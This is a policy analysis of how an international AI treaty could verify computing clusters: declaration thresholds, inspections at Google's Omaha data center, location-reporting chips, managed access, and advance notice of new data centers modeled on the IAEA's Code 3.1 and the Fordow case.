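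The draft aims to keep training below 10²⁴, not 5 × 10²⁶, and its cluster threshold is based on that lower limit. If the parties raised the training limit 500-fold, to 5 × 10²⁶, and wanted the same two-year delay, they could raise the cluster threshold by the same factor, to 8,000 H100-equivalents.

This answers the arithmetic, but the training limit is still open to dispute because it rests more on caution than on measurement. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, as MIRI acknowledges, and it describes its own figure as a gamble. It also expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and by then a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model than it does now. Someone who thinks today's frontier models are safe, and expects the next few to be, has good reason to want a higher training limit and to let much larger clusters go undeclared, while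 someone who shares MIRI's fears could reasonably ask whether a threshold of 16 is low enough.

### Rival numbers

Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a threshold for computing speed: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's plan. The table adds the American reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. All conversions use the H100's 16-bit speed. The last column shows how long a cluster exactly at the threshold, running at half its rated speed, would take to reach the amount of training compute that the same plan regulates or forbids.

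| Plan | Consequence | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Training level (FLOP) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Declare and monitor | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | License | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10²⁵ | 6 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibit | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10²⁷ | 6 years |
| Aguirre | Report | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 8 months |
| Aguirre | Prohibit | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10²⁷ | 8 months |
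| Executive Order 14110 | Report | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 23 days |

Aguirre's limits apply to how fast a single model may run, so a site of any size could comply if it ran many models separately. His figures in H100-equivalents therefore give the size of the largest cluster that one model could use, and a treaty that adopted them as site thresholds would be stricter than he proposed.

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 6,000, but much of that reflects different training limits. The time an owner below the threshold would need to reach the training limit is a better guide to each plan's purpose. Under the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and Scher and colleagues, it would take years, which suits a plan meant to prevent such training. Under the American rule, it would have taken 23 days, which was appropriate because the rule was meant to inform the government who could soon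 train a very large model. The American threshold could therefore work for a treaty meant to provide warning, but not for one meant to enforce a halt.

### What the law requires now

The US Commerce Department's proposed rule came closest to a duty to declare clusters. It covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second (Federal Register, 2024). The executive order had set the link threshold at 100 (Mayer Brown, 2024), so the proposal would have exempted clusters with links between those two speeds. Companies would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

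The proposal did not specify the numerical precision of the operations to be counted. Suppose that all the buildings at Omaha form one cluster, and that Google's chips, like the H100, run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. The site then passed 10²⁰ in November 2024 if 8-bit operations count, but only in June 2026 if the operations must be 16-bit. A company could have used this ambiguity to delay declaring the site by 19 months.

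The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, and nothing seems to have replaced it. As of December 2026, no rule in force in the United States or the European Union appears to require owners to report AI clusters by their computing capacity. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, set thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but these apply to the computation used to train a model, wherever the training takes place.

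The EU requires reports on data centers to help save energy. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, owners and operators report each year on sites where the installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. That is about 420 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present average and about 1,100 at the 2028 average. This threshold is lower than most of those in the table, and European governments already have experience collecting such reports. A treaty could use the reports as a list of places to ask about. But the directive also covers data centers with no AI chips, such as a bank's, and it exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection, including some that other countries would most like to know about.

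### Better algorithms push the number down

A threshold meant to keep a certain capability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty. Suppose that a threshold of 16 H100s gives the right two-year delay today. At the slowest rate, keeping that delay would require a threshold of about five H100s after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. At the fastest rate, the threshold would fall below one chip within the first year.

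Scher and colleagues foresee that the threshold might be cut to eight H100-equivalents. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, that cut would offset less than eight months of it. Their draft also tries to slow this progress by restricting research on algorithms, and the cluster threshold depends heavily on whether those restrictions work. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also accepts that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

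The draft does at least allow quick changes. The head of its technical body may change the size threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council led by the United States and China approves it, and either country can veto it. This is faster than the nuclear arrangement, which requires the inspected state to agree before anything changes. Still, an owner cannot easily comply with a threshold that may halve overnight, and a government with many small clusters would be tempted to use its veto.

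Better algorithms put much less pressure on the threshold in an agreement meant only to give warning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, advises against using a computing threshold to track a fixed level of capability, because that becomes increasingly hard as algorithms improve. It proposes using one to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study is about training, but the same approach works for sites. If the parties want to know about the world's largest clusters, the threshold should rise as those clusters grow, and better algorithms alone do not make it obsolete.

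### Training over slow links

Site thresholds also assume that a big training run needs a big site, because the chips exchange results often. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, so slower connections are enough.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a project that needs 100,000 H100s and spreads them over 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to cheat could still afford the run if this made it 30% more expensive. The 30% is an illustration, because their view that the extra cost would be acceptable is based on what they call a cursory understanding of the research.

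Startups have so far used the method to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which adds that it is unclear how far the method can keep up with frontier models. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is above the level at which Scher and colleagues require approval, and about a seventeenth of the level they forbid. However, more recent modeling in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that sites below the 16-chip line could together exceed the draft's training limit, and Rahman therefore proposes a threshold for memory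 as well.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also reports a broader objection from a scholar named Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. He thinks governing it would require total control over the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. This would be a strong argument if any computers could do the work. But Barnett points out that a few large data centers currently hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. A project that avoids those sites must still obtain chips.

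High thresholds are the most vulnerable to this kind of splitting. With a declaration threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, all 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example would go unreported. With a threshold of 16, the same project would need 6,250 sites to go unreported, each with people who know about it. Barnett suggests limiting memory at unmonitored sites, lowering the permitted size, getting internet providers to help spot suspicious traffic, or using intelligence work. He warns that a smaller permitted size makes tracking more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

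For most agreements, two thresholds would work better, as in the chemical rules. A state would declare clusters from perhaps a few hundred H100-equivalents upward, and inspectors would routinely visit only those with many thousands. A declaration takes much less work than a visit, and 20 medium-sized sites with one owner would stand out on a list. The treaty could also use the register of chips to add together all the clusters that one company controls, so that the company could not avoid reporting by splitting them up.

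The parties could also phase in the lower threshold. Scher and colleagues mention an option in which states declare and centralize sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors would start with the sites that are easiest to find. But a state intending to cheat could use those weeks to move chips from its medium-sized sites into buildings that are much harder to detect.

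## What a declaration contains and how inspectors check it

Google's data center in Omaha, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, exceeds every site threshold compared above, so it can illustrate what a government would have to do about a site large enough to declare. Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out the procedure. This example assumes the treaty took effect on January 1, 2027, with the United States as a party.

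### Declaring the Omaha site

The duty to declare would fall on the American government rather than on Google. Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring companies to report, as it did in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. By May 1, 120 days after the start, the government would send a register of its covered clusters to the agreement's technical body, which coordinates inspections. For each cluster, the register would give:

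- the location
- the type of chip
- the number of chips
- each chip's serial number or other identifier, if it has one
- the interconnects, meaning the links that join the chips

The government would then update the register at least every 90 days, so the first update would be due by July 30.

Serial numbers let inspectors track individual chips, which stops an owner from showing them the same machines at two sites. The declaration lists interconnects because slow links hinder training far more than inference. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Such groups could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data transfer, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. With an accurate list of links, inspectors could check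 for such limits by examining cables and switches, although the newer training methods described earlier would make the limits less effective.

If Google wanted to move chips into or out of Omaha, the technical body would need 14 days' notice and would have to approve the move. Inspectors could watch the chips leave and arrive. Moves within or between member countries would normally get approval, and in an emergency the notice could come afterward.

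Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Without this rule, an owner could write off good chips and send them to a secret site, or repair broken ones there. The paperwork could be considerable. If 2% of Omaha's chips failed each year, and each counted as one H100-equivalent, Google would have about 4,000 broken chips annually, or 11 a day. It would presumably keep them in a sealed store and destroy them in batches while an inspector watched.

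Under the draft, parties should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the chips are doing. Google might have to move ordinary servers out of Omaha, although Scher and colleagues concede that the inconvenience could outweigh the benefit.

### Checking the register against the building

Inspectors at Omaha would need to confirm that the site held the listed chips and no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden clusters inside known data centers as a separate problem from secret sites. A declared data center is a good place to hide a cluster because power lines and cooling equipment would not look suspicious there.

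Counting every chip would be slow. If Omaha's chips were all H100s in servers of eight, there would be about 25,000 servers. Inspectors could instead pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those machines. If 1% of the servers were missing, a check of 300 would very likely reveal it:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Small diversions are much harder to catch this way. Three servers, with 24 H100s, are enough to form an undeclared cluster under the draft's 16-chip rule. To have the same 95% chance of noticing that three were gone, inspectors would have to check about 15,700 servers, or 63% of the site:

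1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 95%

Random checks would therefore be enough for an agreement meant to give warning. To enforce a halt, inspectors would have to count almost everything once, and then use seals and cameras to make sure the count stayed correct.

Harack and colleagues think inspectors can check the building itself using well-established methods from nuclear arms control. A host can show that a building matches its design, and that the machines inside are the declared ones, connected in the declared way. At Omaha, inspectors would walk through each building with the plans and measure it. If a hall was shorter than the plans showed, or a cooling pipe disappeared into a wall, they would ask what was on the other side.

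This should work for large hidden clusters. By the previous section's estimate, 1,000 H100-equivalents need about 200 square meters of floor space, roughly the size of a singles tennis court. But inspectors could easily miss a single rack of 72 newer NVIDIA chips, which is also over the 16-chip threshold and would fit in a storage closet with enough power and cooling.

Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at a site in the early phases and then return only occasionally, such as for random checks or when the owner replaces equipment. Between visits, video and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and motion sensors could detect tampering with the hardware without revealing what the chips were computing. They say this monitoring, done correctly, would not affect the host's security. That seems too optimistic, since a camera in a data hall also films the staff and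 every delivery.

Guarding the exits would be harder than it was at the Votkinsk missile factory. An H100 fits in a backpack, so guards would have to search people as well as trucks.

Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from factory to destruction. This works best for chips made after the treaty starts. For older chips, inspectors would depend on sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Google designs its own TPUs and uses many of them itself, so for Omaha the factories' production records would probably be more useful than sales records. Factories have made only a finite number of chips, so the more of them inspectors can account for across all sites, the smaller any secret project can be, as Harack and colleagues point out.

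Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately, but the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first. Opinions differ most about new devices that would sit outside the chips, for example on network cables, and check what the chips were doing. Harack and colleagues say such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but leave open how hard this would be at scale. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could evade the devices until researchers make substantial progress.

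| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Now, if inspectors get access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Hidden chips or false reports | Soon, but results depend on what people are willing to reveal |
| Devices attached to servers or network cables | Whether the chips do the declared work | Months to years |
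| Secure chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Two to five years, plus time to replace or refit chips |

### Moving small clusters into fewer sites

Under the draft, existing data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their owners install the required security and monitoring equipment. Google, for example, could keep its chips in Omaha. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of monitored facilities. For sites between those sizes, permission to stay seems to depend on whether inspectors can secure the building.

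Chips in small clusters would be moved because inspectors could not keep cameras and staff at every site. Most clusters are small, although a few large sites hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues also want the chips together so that other countries can more easily watch them, and disable them if their owner's government breaks the agreement. Making the chips easier to disable would worry many governments, since an enemy would also have fewer targets to hit.

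Owners would keep legal title to their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. A university with 24 H100s would send them to a monitored data center and use them over the internet. Governments could offer cheap electricity in return, or buy the chips outright. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. It would be a bigger change for a hospital that bought its own machines to keep patient records on site.

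An appendix to the draft sets a faster schedule than the phased option described earlier. The table compares the appendix's deadlines with the time a cluster of each size, running at 8-bit precision and half its rated speed, would need to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Located and monitored by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
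| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines follow the training times closely, so monitoring of a cluster just above each size threshold would begin at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. A cluster just below a threshold could finish one well before monitoring had to begin. For example, a cluster with 9,000 H100s could finish seven such runs by its monitoring deadline on day 10. Owners would have to report every covered cluster to their own government on day 1, which helps if that government is honest, but other countries could not check the smaller clusters until later.

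The appendix also conflicts with Article V, which allows only 120 days for all covered clusters, including the smallest. Two years seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and some countries would first have to build data centers to house them.

### Chips that report their own location

Nobody would have to move chips if inspectors could monitor them anywhere. In principle, a secure chip could show where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server:

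200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip's answers to several servers narrow down where it could be. The chip signs each answer with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that no other machine can answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart see protecting this key as the main security problem. If an owner extracted it, a computer in Omaha could answer for a chip in another country.

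Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Aarne and others, which estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chip protection good enough to resist a capable government that would face major consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Getting enough new chips into use could take about four more years. Refitting old ones might take one or two years, but only if governments already knew where those chips were.

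In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the study, so they counted the two to five years from then. This gives a date between late 2027 and late 2030, though some experts think building verification into chips is impossible.

The record of chip security partly supports the pessimists. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel also reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips designed by each other's companies.

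A treaty would still need a first count even with secure chips, because an owner who wanted to hide old chips could decline to update them. But secure chips could make consolidation temporary. A treaty could let a university take its chips back once they had a location system that experts from both sides had tried and failed to break. Armed forces might also prefer such a system to inspections, because it can reveal only a chip's general location.

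### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors who can confirm that a site is following the rules can usually learn other things there too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to know whether it is doing so. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal without inspections only if

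[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other state detects a project that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheater would lose if the deal ended, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. If p is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the right side is 5 and d must be at least 44%.

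If satellites and spies cannot provide that chance of detection, the first state has to let inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn how to attack it or where it is weak. If they learn enough, the inspecting state can gain more by breaking the deal and using the information than by complying. Sometimes no level of access can reassure one side without endangering the other.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government had nothing left to hide by then, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period applied to large warships, which other countries could count through espionage.

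Rivals sometimes accept inspections despite this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the few cases where they thought the risk was mild. In a later book, Vaynman finds that rivals who expect deception sometimes agree to intensive verification when domestic politics are changing.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI, using the example of an American-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. Inspectors checking such a run might learn how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did national security work and how a leading company organized its training. Even updates to the register would show how fast Google was adding chips, and the destruction certificates would show how often chips failed. Daley also warns that a rival could store such records and learn more from them later with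 better AI.

He expects these problems to reinforce one another. A government afraid of spying restricts the data it provides, so the other side becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then point to that uncertainty and demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

He calls his remedy "filterability". Monitoring equipment and procedures should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes nearly the opposite approach to its register. It requires the technical body to protect secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so China would get the full list of chips at Omaha.

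For Omaha, this may not matter much. Outside researchers already publish estimates of the site's capacity, and Chinese intelligence presumably knows more than they do. Harack and colleagues note that an inspection reveals no secrets to a rival that already has the information. Baker and colleagues add that a list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than records of how they use them, which would include the models and the code. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An intelligence agency's computing center would be a much harder case, because both its location and its work might be secret.

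### Managed access

The usual compromise is managed access, which lets the host protect secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. At Omaha, Google could escort the inspectors, switch off screens and cover equipment unrelated to the count. The inspectors could choose at random which racks to open, and might check a serial number and the cables without accessing any data. Baker and colleagues point out that escorts accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades.

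Scher and colleagues would allow more limited access at sites that matter for national security, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. They accept that other parties might consider this unfair. Harack and colleagues suggest further work on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitoring equipment before an army moved them to a secret location.

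Cryptography may eventually help inspectors check how computing clusters are used. Lawfare describes methods that would let an owner run an agreed test on private data and prove that the result was genuine, while the inspector saw only the result. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he still considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could keep information secret from a hostile state.

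Managed access leaves some doubt even when everyone follows the rules. An inspector cannot tell whether a covered rack contains Google's trade secrets or undeclared chips. Inspecting racks at random helps, but only if the host cannot put too many of them off limits. The doubt is greatest at military sites, where inspectors would have the least access and a government would have the best opportunity to hide a forbidden project.

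Challenge inspections are supposed to resolve such suspicions. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council must decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. It would be better if the accused government could control how the visit takes place but could not block it.

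How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would pose no worse problems than those nuclear treaties overcame. It recommends starting with an incomplete system and giving inspectors the authority to close the gaps quickly once governments want them to.

The nuclear record also includes failures. In 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. An AI treaty could have a similar gap if governments open commercial sites such as Omaha to inspectors but exempt their military ones.

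## Advance notice of planned data centers

The two buildings that Epoch AI expects at Omaha in 2028 would together hold about 705,000 H100-equivalents, three and a half times what the site has now. If inspectors heard about these buildings before construction began, they could study the floor plans, ask for places to mount cameras, and look at the foundations before they were covered. The IAEA has wanted this kind of notice for nuclear plants since 1992, and its dispute with Iran over the rule is a useful guide to wording a similar rule in an AI treaty.

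### The two versions of Code 3.1

Code 3.1 is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, which are separate from the main safeguards agreement. The 1976 version required design information for a new facility "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material first arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Since nuclear plants take years to build, a state could wait until a plant was nearly finished to report it. In 1992, the year after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret program, the IAEA's board adopted an earlier deadline.

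Under the modified code, a state reports in stages, which the IAEA sets out in its guidance:

- Preliminary information is due as soon as the state decides to build the facility or to authorize its construction, whichever comes first.
- More details follow as the design develops.
- A full design questionnaire, based on preliminary construction plans, is due at least 180 days before construction starts.
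- A second questionnaire, describing the plant as built, is due at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

The first notice can be very short. The IAEA gives the example "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each", with the location and drawings to follow. Even this lets the agency plan its budget, and the state can still change the design to make monitoring easier and cheaper.

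Iran accepted the modified code in a letter of February 26, 2003. On March 29, 2007, it told the IAEA that it had suspended the code, which its parliament had never ratified, and would return to the 1976 version. The next day, the IAEA asked Iran to reconsider. In the agency's view, neither side can change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and the safeguards agreement provides no way to suspend them. Iran also cited the 1976 version when it kept inspectors out of a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that the site was far from ready to receive nuclear material.

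On September 21, 2009, Iran informed the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the United States, the United Kingdom and France publicly revealed the project, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The plant was at Fordow, near Qom. Inspectors who visited on October 26 and 27 found a facility for about 3,000 centrifuges at an advanced stage of construction, but no centrifuges installed yet.

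Iran said that construction of the plant started in the second half of 2007. But the IAEA had commercial satellite images of building work at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) concluded that Iran had failed to meet the modified code even if Iran's date was right.

By that date, Iran was about two years late under the modified code but early under the 1976 version. Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011. If uranium had arrived on the first day of that year, the 1976 version would have required notice by July 5, 2010, more than nine months after Iran's letter.

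The legal consequences were also unclear. Months before Fordow became public, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) had called Iran's return to the old 180-day rule inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but hard to describe as a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement requires only that design information be provided "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, and the IAEA had accepted the old rule as meeting that requirement for some 22 years. An AI treaty should therefore put the duty to report a decision to build in its main text, even if the numbers go in an annex.

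In a resolution on November 27, 2009, the IAEA urged Iran to apply the modified code and to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility (IAEA, 2009; Arms Control Today, *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*). Iran later returned to the modified code but stopped applying it again on February 23, 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has since publicly announced new reactors without sending the agency early design information.

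Advance notice of a facility is of little use unless it includes coordinates and inspectors visit promptly. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. As of November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

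### How long a data center takes to build

A developer first secures land, applies for a grid connection and seeks permits, often at the same time. Crews then clear the ground, lay foundations and put up the steel frame, roof and walls. The substation and cooling equipment follow. Chips usually come near the end because they are by far the most expensive part and bring in no revenue until they have power. "First power" generally means that one building or phase has started running, while work continues on the rest.

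In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated how long a 100-megawatt AI data center would take to begin operating in each of ten countries. Their estimates included 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They counted from when the developer announced the project or began construction, so the figures leave out most of the planning and the search for land. They also assumed the site would take another year to reach full power, and they were less confident in their estimates outside the United States.

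A data center's lead time depends heavily on where its electricity comes from. For American sites, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 18 months with on-site power, such as gas turbines, and 30 months with a grid connection. In the United Kingdom, the grid connection alone takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere.

The fastest projects take much less time than these averages. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying and energized its 147-megawatt first phase in 13 months. Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts running for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, within 18 months. At the other extreme, the American company Colt began operating a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

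### Choosing the event that triggers a notice

A treaty could start the clock at any of these steps. The lead times below are rough and draw on the cases above.

| Trigger | Time before first power | How others could check it | What an owner could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Two to six years | Land registry | Whether the land was for a data center |
| Grid application | Up to five years or more, but none for a site with only on-site power | Utility's records | Whether the request was serious |
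| Decision to build | 18 to 30 months | Contracts, minutes, interviews | Which meeting made the decision |
| Permit application | One to two years | Public files, in some countries | Whether the permit covered the whole project |
| Ground clearing | 13 to 18 months at fast sites | Satellite images | Very little |
| Chip delivery | Weeks to a few months | Chip register and inspectors | Very little |

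The earlier triggers are generally easier to dispute. If notice is due when a state decides to build, the date of that decision may be contested, as it was for Fordow, where different accounts put it in 2007, in 2006 or even earlier. A grid application leaves a dated record with another organization, though this is less reassuring where the government owns the utility. Ground clearing is hard to deny, but the design is mostly settled by the time it starts.

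An AI treaty could borrow the modified code's phrase "whichever is earlier" and require notice within 30 days of the first of four events: a decision to build, a paid grid application, a permit application or the start of ground clearing. An owner could still dispute when it decided to build, but satellite images of ground clearing would show that the notice period had begun. A final notice before chips arrive would cover projects that need no new building.

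Later triggers would lose most of the available warning time. The US Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have covered only the next six months, and by that stage a site like Abilene is already about half built. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for 14 days' notice of chip transfers, which would come when the building was practically finished.

The threshold for notice would probably have to be set in megawatts, since developers know how much power they want long before they choose their chips. Because chips do more computation with the same power each year, the parties should plan to lower the threshold regularly.

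### What to report, and when plans change

The first notice for a data center could be about a page long and contain:

- the coordinates and boundary of the site
- the owner and the future operator, including the parent of any shell company
- the planned power for computing equipment, in total and for each building
- the source of the electricity
- the expected dates of ground clearing, first chips, first power and full power
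- any other use of the site, civilian or military

The last item matters because shared sites are harder to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, for example, that other power-hungry computers would make readings of the whole site's power draw nearly useless. If the parties learn about a shared site early, they can ask for a separate building with its own meter and entrance while that is still cheap.

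Floor plans, cable routes and the expected chip type could come later, when the company files its building plans with local authorities. Final drawings, showing the building as built, would be due before the chips arrived. The site would then go on the regular register.

Plans for a data center will change many times before it opens. For nuclear facilities, the IAEA requires states to report significant changes as soon as they decide on them, and to confirm the details after finishing the work. The agency needs early notice because it may have to move cameras or install new equipment. Minor changes can wait for the next inventory report.

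According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, the agency later complained that Iran had made a substantial change at Fordow affecting its production of highly enriched uranium without advance notice. Iran's nuclear chief called the complaint incorrect. To avoid such arguments, an AI treaty should define a significant change by numbers where it can. The definition could include, for example, any increase of more than 10% in planned power, any new building or power plant, and any shift of more than three months in the date of first power. A new operator or a military tenant should count at any size. Smaller changes could go into the register's 90-day updates.

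### Company timelines and satellite images

A notice would depend largely on what the developer told its government, and developers' public claims have a mixed record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares permits and such claims with images of two sites.

In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman. An image from the day before shows a site boundary and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate. Khazna expected the center to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 21, 2025, it had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. It reported that day that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest the steel was only nearing completion around August.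 The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

Khazna's original schedule allowed less than a year from the announcement to first operation. The revised one allows about 26 months, which is much closer to the Emirati average of 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues later estimated. That average may include Ajman, however. Inspectors would do better to plan their visits around typical building times at first, then move toward the company's dates as images confirm them. They should also ask for milestones that are visible from above, such as a closed roof over the first hall.

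The permit records for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, understated the number of gas turbines there. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The photographs came from a specially commissioned flight, although the Federation thinks commercial satellite images could have shown the same thing. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the permits a little differently, saying that xAI ran turbines before the authorities had issued formal air permits.

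The Federation's analyst also used images to help check the grid supply at Colossus. One substation had a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, and another was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that the second would supply roughly the same amount. The local utility's public figures matched this estimate.

For a treaty, an error like the one in Memphis is more serious than a late building. A late building delays the computing that worries other countries, but unreported turbines could mean that more of it is coming than anyone expected. Two sites are too few to show how common either error is, but they do show that notices and images work best together, especially since the Federation doubts that images alone can find even very large data centers at unknown locations. A notice gives analysts the coordinates, and images can then show whether the construction matches the notice.

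### Secrecy, phantom projects and converted buildings

Developers often buy land through shell companies so that sellers don't raise the price and competitors don't learn their plans. A treaty could keep the first notice confidential between governments until the company applied for a public permit. But the notice would still show a rival government how much computing power a country expected to have two years from now. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centers are, but that applies only to existing sites. Disclosing future capacity is a real concession, but the agreement is meant to give this kind of warning, so the parties would have to accept it in return for the same information about each other.

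Fear of attack is harder to answer. Iran told the IAEA that it had set up Fordow as a backup because of military threats against Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention Iranian threats against AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate project in the Emirates. Advance notice would add little danger for a site as well known as Stargate. It could add more for a military data center, and governments would probably insist on sending less detail about those.

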